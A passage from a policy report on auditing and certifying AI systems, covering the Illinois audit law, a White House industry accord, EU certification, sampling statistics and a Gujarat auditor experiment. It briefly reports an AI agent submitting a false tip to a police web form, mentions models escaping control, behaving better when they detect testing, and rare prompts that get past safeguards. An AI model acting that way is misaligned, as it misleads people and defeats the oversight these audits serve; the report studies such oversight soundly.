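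The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The access clause does not expressly mention testing a model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that a model is among the necessary "materials", but a company could dispute this. Whether the audit could reach AAL-2 would depend on how that dispute was resolved.

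The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess its internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the method and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that a signature requirement improves results.

The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must normally describe each redaction and give the reason for it. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The state has no express right to the full report, so officials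 may have to judge an audit without seeing the evidence the auditor relied on.

According to Levi and colleagues, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the publicity would probably do more harm than the fine.

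The Act also defines harm narrowly. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The weapons claim fits this definition well, but emotional dependence on a chatbot and the hospital's missing allergies do not.

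Illinois built on a 2025 California law that lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies' expertise while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The Illinois Act gives much of the verification to private auditors. California and Virginia have begun work on registers or licences for such auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

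### What six companies have promised

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal controls on their models, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Duball reports that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

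The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists what the White House published that evening:

| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Create an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
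| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive nothing for two years and still have kept this promise. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board review, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The report doesn't name an auditor chosen by any of the six companies.

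Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, another could give full access to a firm it had no ties to, and both could say they had complied. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

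The White House says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". If the companies read this narrowly, their auditors will examine models and leave out the security and management decisions that contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. The technical controls will at least address that kind of incident, since they are supposed to keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways.

On 18 September, before the accord, the AI Evaluator Forum had published firmer terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter welcomed calls from leaders of several frontier companies for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Its signatories ask every frontier company to admit several evaluation organisations, allow them to disclose their methods and the access they had, and encourage them to say where they disagree.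 They also say an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company and should control what it publishes. The Illinois Act forbids the company and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but it does not give the auditor control over publication.

Evaluators who work inside a company could eventually provide close to AAL-3 assurance, since they would be present when managers made decisions, but they might also come to depend on the company's goodwill. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. That will depend largely on the access terms, above all on whether evaluators can publish an unwelcome finding without permission.

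### What an institute could contribute

An AI safety institute could improve these audits without carrying them out, and could begin by writing the criteria. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but such standards barely exist for frontier AI. An institute could specify, for example, how many times an auditor should try to get round a safeguard, and with how much computing power, before reporting that it held. The British institute's research on token budgets would help in setting these amounts.

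In the United States, criteria like these could gain some force without a new law. Illinois requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, and the auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. If NIST published a standard for testing safeguards and a company adopted it, the auditor would have to check the company against it. A company could instead explain in its framework why it took another approach.

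An institute could also run tests that involve classified knowledge. A private firm can ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen, but it may not know which missing step has kept past weapons programmes from succeeding. Government scientists could run that part of the test on the same version of the model and give the auditor only the conclusion. The auditor would have to say in its report that it had relied on a test it could not inspect. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

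The remaining task is to review finished audits. Staff could read an auditor's working papers, repeat a few of its tests and ask why it left certain systems out. This costs much less than a full audit. Ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would use up the US centre's annual budget, but the centre might be able to afford to check a sample of other people's work. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate non-profit body to hold auditors to account, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Government would approve its standards, and an institute could lend it technical staff.

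The reviewer needs the full report for any of this. Under the Illinois Act, the state gets only a redacted copy, and a federal institute gets only what the public sees. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests if they reach state officials, so legislators evidently expected officials to receive some of them. Until a law requires companies to share these documents with an institute, the institute would have to persuade them to do so.

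### Could audits become paperwork?

Many people who have been through a corporate audit will suspect that an audit of an AI company would create a lot of paperwork but do little to improve safety. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and list audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems for AI auditing.

The Illinois Act is vulnerable to this because each company writes the framework that its auditor will use. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but the company decides most of what it says about them. A company could therefore pass by promising little and doing it, while a company that broke a few of its own demanding rules would have those failures described in a public report. Over time, companies could respond by promising less.

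Levi and colleagues, lawyers writing for companies, advise developers to arrange audits so that they disrupt the business as little as possible, and suggest running a trial audit before the law requires a real one. This is sensible advice. A trial might uncover real faults, but it could also give a company time to tidy its files without changing how it works.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors test whether a company's documents are true. An AAL-2 auditor repeats the company's tests, asks junior staff what happens when a release is running late, and compares the model on sale with the one described in the safety case. The auditor also sets its own criteria and can widen its inquiries when something looks wrong. Such an auditor could have discovered that OpenAI was ignoring its staff's warnings, even if every policy document was in order.

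This is a good answer to the objection, but only for audits that use these methods. The accord does not require any of them. Illinois requires some of the conditions for them, such as access to the necessary materials and a description of the method, but does not require the auditor to test a model or talk to anyone below senior management.

Written commitments also have some value. Under the Illinois Act, a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company in the example wrote that it applied its weapons filter to every customer and an auditor found a customer without the filter, the attorney general could cite that specific statement in court. The company could avoid that risk by describing its safeguards vaguely, so a reviewer should first check how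 precise the framework is.

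## How a certification scheme for AI would work

Under the Illinois Act, an auditor checks a company against a framework the company wrote itself. A certifier uses a published standard instead, so two companies with the same certificate should have met the same requirements. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an AI certification process that changes with the technology, at a summit in Dublin in October 2026. Keeping certification current will be difficult because a certificate describes a system as it was when somebody tested it.

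### From a standard to a certificate

The EU's AI Act sets out a full certification procedure, which shows what each step involves.

The procedure starts when the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. The Commission then checks whether the text accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

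EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies now have an official standard for organising their work, but they are still waiting for standards on how their systems should perform, such as the one on cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as its planned publication date.

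A standard also needs an objective. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by a panel of academics, auditors and companies, found that early AI standards described how to make decisions but not what those decisions should achieve. It argues that governments have to set the objectives. If no public body sets a limit on missed allergies, for example, a committee of suppliers will set one, or each supplier will set its own.

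Someone then has to turn the requirement into a test method. A rule that a system must be "accurate" is hard for a certifier to test on its own. For the hospital's assistant, the method would specify which patient records to use and how many, what counts as an omission, who checks the letters, and how many omissions the assistant may make. Measurement is one of the technical challenges covered in a European report on assessing AI, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*.

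The next step is to find a certifier, which EU law calls a notified body. A national authority designates each one for particular technologies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act and added a list of codes for these designations. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents come under another. A body designated only for systems that process images could not certify the hospital's assistant. Certifiers also need enough customers to justify hiring and training staff. The Certification Working Group suggests that governments create some of that demand through their own purchasing.

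*Annex VII* of the EU's AI Act describes the examination. The company applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most lenient. The body examines the company's quality management system and the product's technical documents. Where relevant, it gets full access to the company's training and testing data. If the company's tests do not satisfy the body, the body must run others itself.

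Under the EU rule, the notified body can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. An AAL-3 auditor would have white-box access from the start. The EU rule protects trade secrets, but it also means many certifiers will never look inside the model.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to five years for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and four years for other systems. A four-year certificate issued when ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 would have expired only last month.

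The notified body therefore has to carry out periodic audits after it issues a certificate. It can also visit the places where the company develops its systems and test a certified product again. If the product no longer meets the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline. The company can appeal. The body must also tell its national authority about every refusal and withdrawal, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*.

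### Models, products, management systems and people

A hospital that sees the word "certified" in a sales brochure should find out what the certificate covers.

| What the certificate covers | What the hospital learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How the model did on specified tests | How it behaves with the supplier's instructions and the hospital's records |
| The product | How the assistant performed in its intended use | How it will perform after a change or in another use |
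| The management system | That the supplier has procedures for its AI work and follows them | How often the assistant makes mistakes |
| A person | That someone has a defined set of skills | Whether anyone followed that person's advice |

The EU's conformity assessment applies to AI systems, such as a hospital's assistant, and does not certify general-purpose models. This makes sense because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Brinsa, a consultant, compares an assistant that drafts an email for someone to review with an agent that can send the email itself. He argues that approval should cover a documented combination of the model, the actions it may take and the controls on it.

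He describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was doing practice tasks on random web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted a false tip. Its instructions ruled out logging in and making purchases but did not mention submitting forms. Certifying the model would probably not have revealed this gap, but certifying the product could have closed it if the certifier had required a list of permitted actions.

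ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known standard for managing AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, make people responsible for them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Certificates for standards of this kind usually last three years, with a check every year. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and sets many of its own targets, so one certified supplier could make ten times as many mistakes as another.

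Europe also has a standard, EN 18274, published in 2026, that sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. A certificate of a person's competence does not expire when a model changes, but the hospital would learn little from it about the product it was buying.

### What the EU and Singapore schemes attest

In the EU, companies will assess many high-risk systems themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules, and the Digital Omnibus changed some of them along with the dates.

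| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The company, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The company | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

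A company that assesses itself checks its own quality management system and technical documents, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. The company takes on legal responsibility for the result, but no third party confirms it. An employer buying software to sort job applications might see that it conforms with the AI Act and wrongly assume that an outsider has tested it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems later if enough notified bodies are available.

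The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and to national authorities and assessment arrangements that were not ready. These problems make each other worse. A company that makes biometric systems can assess them itself only if official standards exist. Without those standards, it must go to a notified body, which then has none to check against either.

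Systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that launched the assistant in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. If the supplier intended it for public authorities, the exemption would end in August 2030.

Singapore took a lighter approach in 2022, when its government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies could use on their own systems. A company runs technical tests of properties such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about its procedures, and gets a report it can show to customers. AI Verify set no pass mark, and the government did not guarantee that a tested system was safe or free of bias.

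A report from AI Verify is thus closer to an evaluation than to a certificate. A buyer can still compare the results with its own needs. But if the company ran the tests itself, the buyer has to trust that the company chose suitable data and reported everything it found.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a standard requires that the hospital's assistant leave an allergy out of fewer than 1 in 10,000 letters. A certifier checks *n* letters and finds no omissions. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

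If a certifier finds no omissions in 300 letters, it can claim an omission rate of under 1 in 100, and if it finds none in 3,000, it can claim under 1 in 1,000. To claim under 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 letters with no omissions, or about 47,000 in total if it finds one.

At five minutes per letter, a clinician would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000 letters, which is well over a year of full-time work. The certifier could use another AI model to check the letters, but models used this way often made mistakes in the institutes' joint exercises. If the model missed a quarter of the omissions, the certifier would need 40,000 clean letters instead of 30,000.

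The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue of AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The study ran each question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer correctly on a single try, and the chance that it would answer a whole group correctly on 16 tries, four for each variant.

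| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right on all 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 |

The researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. The gap between the columns still matters to a buyer. A hospital that saw only the 93.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 might not guess that the model would make at least one mistake on about a quarter of the groups.

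GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were mostly consistent. It would get about 2.1 per cent of the questions wrong on all four tries, and give a mixture of right and wrong answers on only about 0.4 per cent. Asking such a model the same question thousands of times would therefore add almost no information. The certifier needs 30,000 letters about different patients. Even then, if the assistant fails mainly on very long records and the sample contains few of them, the measured failure rate will be too low.

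The threshold in the standard should also take account of how well people do. In the same study, people working without tools correctly answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions, one from each group. The hospital should find out how often its doctors leave out an allergy before it requires the assistant to make fewer than 1 omission in 10,000.

A clean test result becomes less informative when the product's use changes. A certifier might test the assistant on records from a surgical ward, where most patients stay for a few days. If the hospital then starts using it for elderly patients with decades of notes, the 30,000 clean letters are evidence about a different task.

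Attackers cause a more serious problem because they do not choose their inputs at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of 30,000 random prompts has a 97 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly and share it with others. A certifier should therefore report how much skill, time and computing power testers used without breaking the safeguards, and should not convert the result into a failure rate. A model can also behave better in a test than in use if it detects that it is being tested.

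Finally, the product may change, even if the model stays the same. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for getting all 16 tries right fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent. A supplier might make a similar change to save money and regard it as minor.

### When the model changes three weeks later

Suppose that in March 2029 the assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A notified body tests it on 3,000 letters and finds no missing allergies, which supports a failure rate of under 1 in 1,000. It issues a five-year certificate for that version of the assistant running on that version of the underlying model. Three weeks later, the AI company retires the model and sends all requests to its successor.

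Kelly and colleagues had a similar problem. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions in the summer of 2026, but by their final tests, requests for that model were going to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They left the older model out of their results, but a hospital in the middle of treating patients cannot drop a product so easily.

The hospital's staff see the same screen as before, but nobody has tested the new model's letters. The new model may well be better on average. Claude Fable's score for getting all 16 tries right rose from 49.7 to 73.7 per cent between versions 5.1 and 5.2. But the certificate was based on a test for missing allergies, and a model that writes clearer, shorter summaries could leave out more allergies.

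What happens next depends partly on the contract between the supplier and the AI company. The Omnibus requires them to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier needs to comply with the Act, and either can be fined for failing to do so. The supplier should insist on advance notice of any new model and continued access to the old one while it tests the replacement. A small supplier may find it hard to get these terms from one of the world's largest companies.

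The supplier must also work out whether the new model is a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment under the Act. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale, if the supplier planned the changes and documented them at the first assessment. A different model from another company would be unlikely to qualify. For smaller changes, Annex VII lets a notified body add a supplement to the existing certificate. That part of the annex does not apply directly to medical devices, which follow the procedures in their own law, but the notified body faces much the same choice.

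The certifier then has to decide how much testing to repeat. Another 3,000 clean letters would support the original claim for the new model. Testing 300 would take a tenth of the time but support only a claim that the rate is under 1 in 100. A sensible certifier would agree a plan with the supplier before issuing the certificate. The supplier would test each new model on a fresh set of letters and switch only if it passed.

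If the old model is no longer available, the certifier should suspend the certificate until the tests are complete. The hospital could then stop using the assistant or have staff check every letter against the patient's record. If the supplier doesn't report the change, the certifier may not discover it until the next periodic audit, and the hospital could rely for months on a certificate issued for the old model.

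### Possible roles for an institute

An AI safety institute could write standards, supply tests, issue certificates or help its government decide which foreign certificates to accept.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that institutes are well suited to writing standards because they have technical expertise, government credibility and foreign partners, and can bring domestic experts together. The main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are slower. They depend on proposals from their members, usually revise a standard only every five years, and charge for access to most of their texts.

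A quick process, however, may exclude people whom the result will affect. Fort rates cooperation among the governments that signed the Seoul statement high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, and rates a globally inclusive process the reverse. She therefore suggests dividing the work among different groups. For example, the Seoul governments could agree on safety thresholds for frontier models while a group that includes China planned responses to incidents.

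Europe has already had to limit participation in writing AI standards to finish them faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the two bodies may skip the final vote on an AI standard if the earlier consultation goes well, and leave any comments for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on 27 November 2026 for more openness about how these standards are written. An institute that drafted standards mainly with the developers that give it access would deserve similar criticism.

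**Supplying tests** is the role closest to what the institutes already do. A standard could require a certifier to use an institute's test for dangerous biological knowledge, and the institute could update the questions without rewriting the standard. The institute could publish some questions and keep the rest secret, as Kelly and colleagues did when they released 112 of their questions and held back 432.

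Mistakes in a secret test are harder to challenge. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of their 251 remaining groups of questions in a quality check, because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and faulty grading. A company that fails a secret test needs a way to have the questions reviewed, perhaps by an independent expert allowed to see them. The institute would also need help from sector regulators, since the hospital would learn nothing about missing allergies from a test of biological knowledge.

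If a public institute issued certificates itself, it would lose no fees by refusing one, and it could use classified knowledge. Buyers might also find one official certificate easier to understand than several private ones. But the institute would need many more staff and a legal right of access. Once it had certified a product, it might also be reluctant to publicise a fault that its own tests had missed.

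The EU has found a compromise in which public officials keep responsibility for assessments without having to do every test themselves. The Omnibus makes the EU's AI Office responsible for some assessments before a product goes on sale, including those of high-risk systems that need outside assessment and that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That group excludes most regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission must give the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the company directly. It can immediately take the work away from a notified body that does it badly.

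Buyers can come to see an institute as a certifier even if it never issues a certificate. An article in the business magazine Raconteur warns that buyers remain responsible for how they use a model that the British institute has tested. Yet the article also says the institute can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp and may filter out the worst models, when in fact it does neither.

This confusion could make a buyer less careful. A hospital manager might hear that the government had tested the underlying model and decide to check fewer letters, even though the institute had tested only for cyberattacks. The institute could make this less likely by stating at the top of every report which version it tested, when, and which risks it did not test. Its agreements with developers could also forbid them to use its name in advertising. If journalists and buyers still treated a test as approval, the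 institute would have to correct them publicly, even if that might annoy a company whose cooperation it needs.

### Recognising certificates from other countries

A British supplier that wants to sell its assistant in France and Japan might have to pay for three assessments of the same product. Under mutual recognition, countries accept assessments by one another's certifiers.

Countries can accept one another's certifiers without accepting one another's rules. *Article 39* of the EU's AI Act allows certifiers outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the EU's requirements. Under such an agreement, a certifier in London could assess the assistant against the Act. A certificate showing that the assistant met a British standard would still not be enough unless the EU accepted that the standard gave equivalent protection, which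 is a much larger political decision. *Recital 127* encourages the European Commission to pursue recognition agreements with other countries.

The countries would also need to trust each other's tests. In the institutes' first joint exercise, a pass mark of 80 per cent on the reading test would have meant that the same model passed in Washington and failed in London. To recognise each other's certificates, countries would have to agree on the test method, including the instructions, computing budget and grading, and check regularly that their certifiers get similar results.

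Institutes could organise those checks, since the international network has run three joint exercises and knows where such differences come from. Governments would still have to make the agreement, and the US centre, whose job includes resisting foreign regulation, may be unwilling to help American companies prove that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Companies may also seek certification in the most lenient country. The EU's ban on applying to two notified bodies at once would have to extend across borders, and each government would need the right to stop accepting certificates from a body that did poor work. Certifiers would also have to share problems quickly. If the London certifier suspended the assistant's certificate because its model had changed, a hospital in Lyon using the same product would need to know that day.

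## Accrediting, assigning and paying private auditors

Companies usually pay the private auditors and certifiers that examine them. A company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, and it may avoid auditors known to be strict. The Illinois Act bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer still chooses its own auditor, as do the companies that signed the White House accord.

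Careful auditors also have reason to dislike this arrangement. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that a credible market stops auditors who do poor work from undercutting those who do it properly.

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest besides money. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. An evaluator may also want early access to models for its own research, and its staff may hope to work for the developer one day. Changing who pays would not remove these ties, but it does affect how honestly auditors report.

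### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly private audit since 1996. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board.

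The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. Plants that disclosed a payment paid about 24,000 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

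The researchers worked with the board to change the system for about half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
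4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges took readings at a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the true levels in both groups.

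Where plants chose the auditor, 93 per cent of the reports on airborne particles showed levels within the legal limit, but repeat checks found that 59 per cent of readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the experiment.

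The plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. This result is less solid than the one on honesty. The fall was mostly in water pollution, a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them.

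Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but everyone in the reformed group became eligible for it at once. They also think the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's strict rules for auditors did not work while the plants being audited controlled the fee. American states are now writing similar rules for AI auditors, and the Gujarat experiment is a reason to doubt that such rules will be enough.

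Plants in both groups also knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. An AI company that knows when and how an auditor will test its model could similarly prepare the model for the test, whoever pays the auditor.

The repeat checks would be harder to copy. Auditors and checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same standard equipment, and AI has nothing comparable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Even the British and American institutes got different but equally valid reading scores for the same model. A bonus for matching the checker's score could therefore encourage auditors to copy the checker's methods, including any mistakes. It would be safer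 to reward auditors for keeping records complete enough for someone else to reproduce their results.

AI also has far fewer companies to audit. If there were six, repeating one in five complete audits would mean checking about one company a year. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would give each auditor a reason to be careful. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat study each year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. If only three firms are competent to audit a frontier developer, choosing among them at random offers limited protection, because the developer will soon know all three well.

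Finally, the pollution board could impose serious penalties. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. Honest reports probably changed the plants' behaviour because their operators feared how the board would respond. Illinois officials will see only redacted reports and can impose only fines that are small for such large companies. An honest auditor might therefore have less effect there than in Gujarat, although publicity could make up some of the difference.

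### How the American accounting overseer works

American public companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress left this arrangement in place but created a supervisor for the auditors through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit corporation, decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them.

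The board also sets auditing standards and inspects the firms. Under the Act, it inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, and check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Most of the board's funding comes from a compulsory fee on public companies.

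This makes a bad audit riskier for the auditor, but an auditor that upsets its client can still lose the work. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

An AI version of the board could inspect auditors' work without choosing the auditors. The non-profit overseer proposed alongside the four AI Assurance Levels would follow this model. The model would be relatively easy to introduce because companies could keep their current auditors, but it would also preserve the conflict of interest that caused so much trouble in Gujarat.

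### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would change who picks and pays the auditor. Audit firms would apply to it for accreditation and show that they met minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees, which would finance the accredited firms and help new ones enter the market. When a company needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign it a firm. The government would directly oversee the audit firms.

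The Federation would rather the government supervise private auditors than do all the testing itself. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies, leaving them more open to partisan influence. The clearinghouse could be open to the same influence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president with similar influence over a clearinghouse could send lenient auditors to friendly companies and strict ones to critics. Drawing auditors at random from a published list would make this harder to do unnoticed.

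The greater weakness is that participation would be voluntary. The plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were assigned, so the experiment provides little evidence about a system that companies could leave. A developer that expected a bad report could stay outside the clearinghouse and hire its own auditor. Lawmakers could address this by accepting only assigned auditors for audits the law requires, or federal agencies could refuse to buy from developers that stayed out.

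Others have proposed pooling the money without a federal body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. Philanthropists could add to it. Such a fund would be better protected from politicians, but it could not force a developer to give assessors access.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The leading AI companies would fund it and volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that this would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Industry funding does not have to undermine oversight. Public companies pay for the accounting board, but they cannot withhold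 the fee when an inspection goes badly. A body that relied on companies to volunteer their models would have to worry about annoying them.

### New rules in California, Virginia and Britain

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026). Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing, and the British roadmap of 2025 is a policy statement. None of the four stops companies from choosing their own auditors.

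| Measure | Stage | How an auditor qualifies | Who pays for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The state recognises firms with demonstrated expertise | The company may, at market rates |
| AB 1405, California | Law; register due by 1 January 2029 | The firm registers and describes its methods | The company may, if the fee is reasonable |
| HB 797, Virginia | Study; licensing bill expected in early 2027 | Not decided | Not decided |
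| UK roadmap | Policy | Individuals earn certificates first; accreditation of firms comes later | The client, as now |

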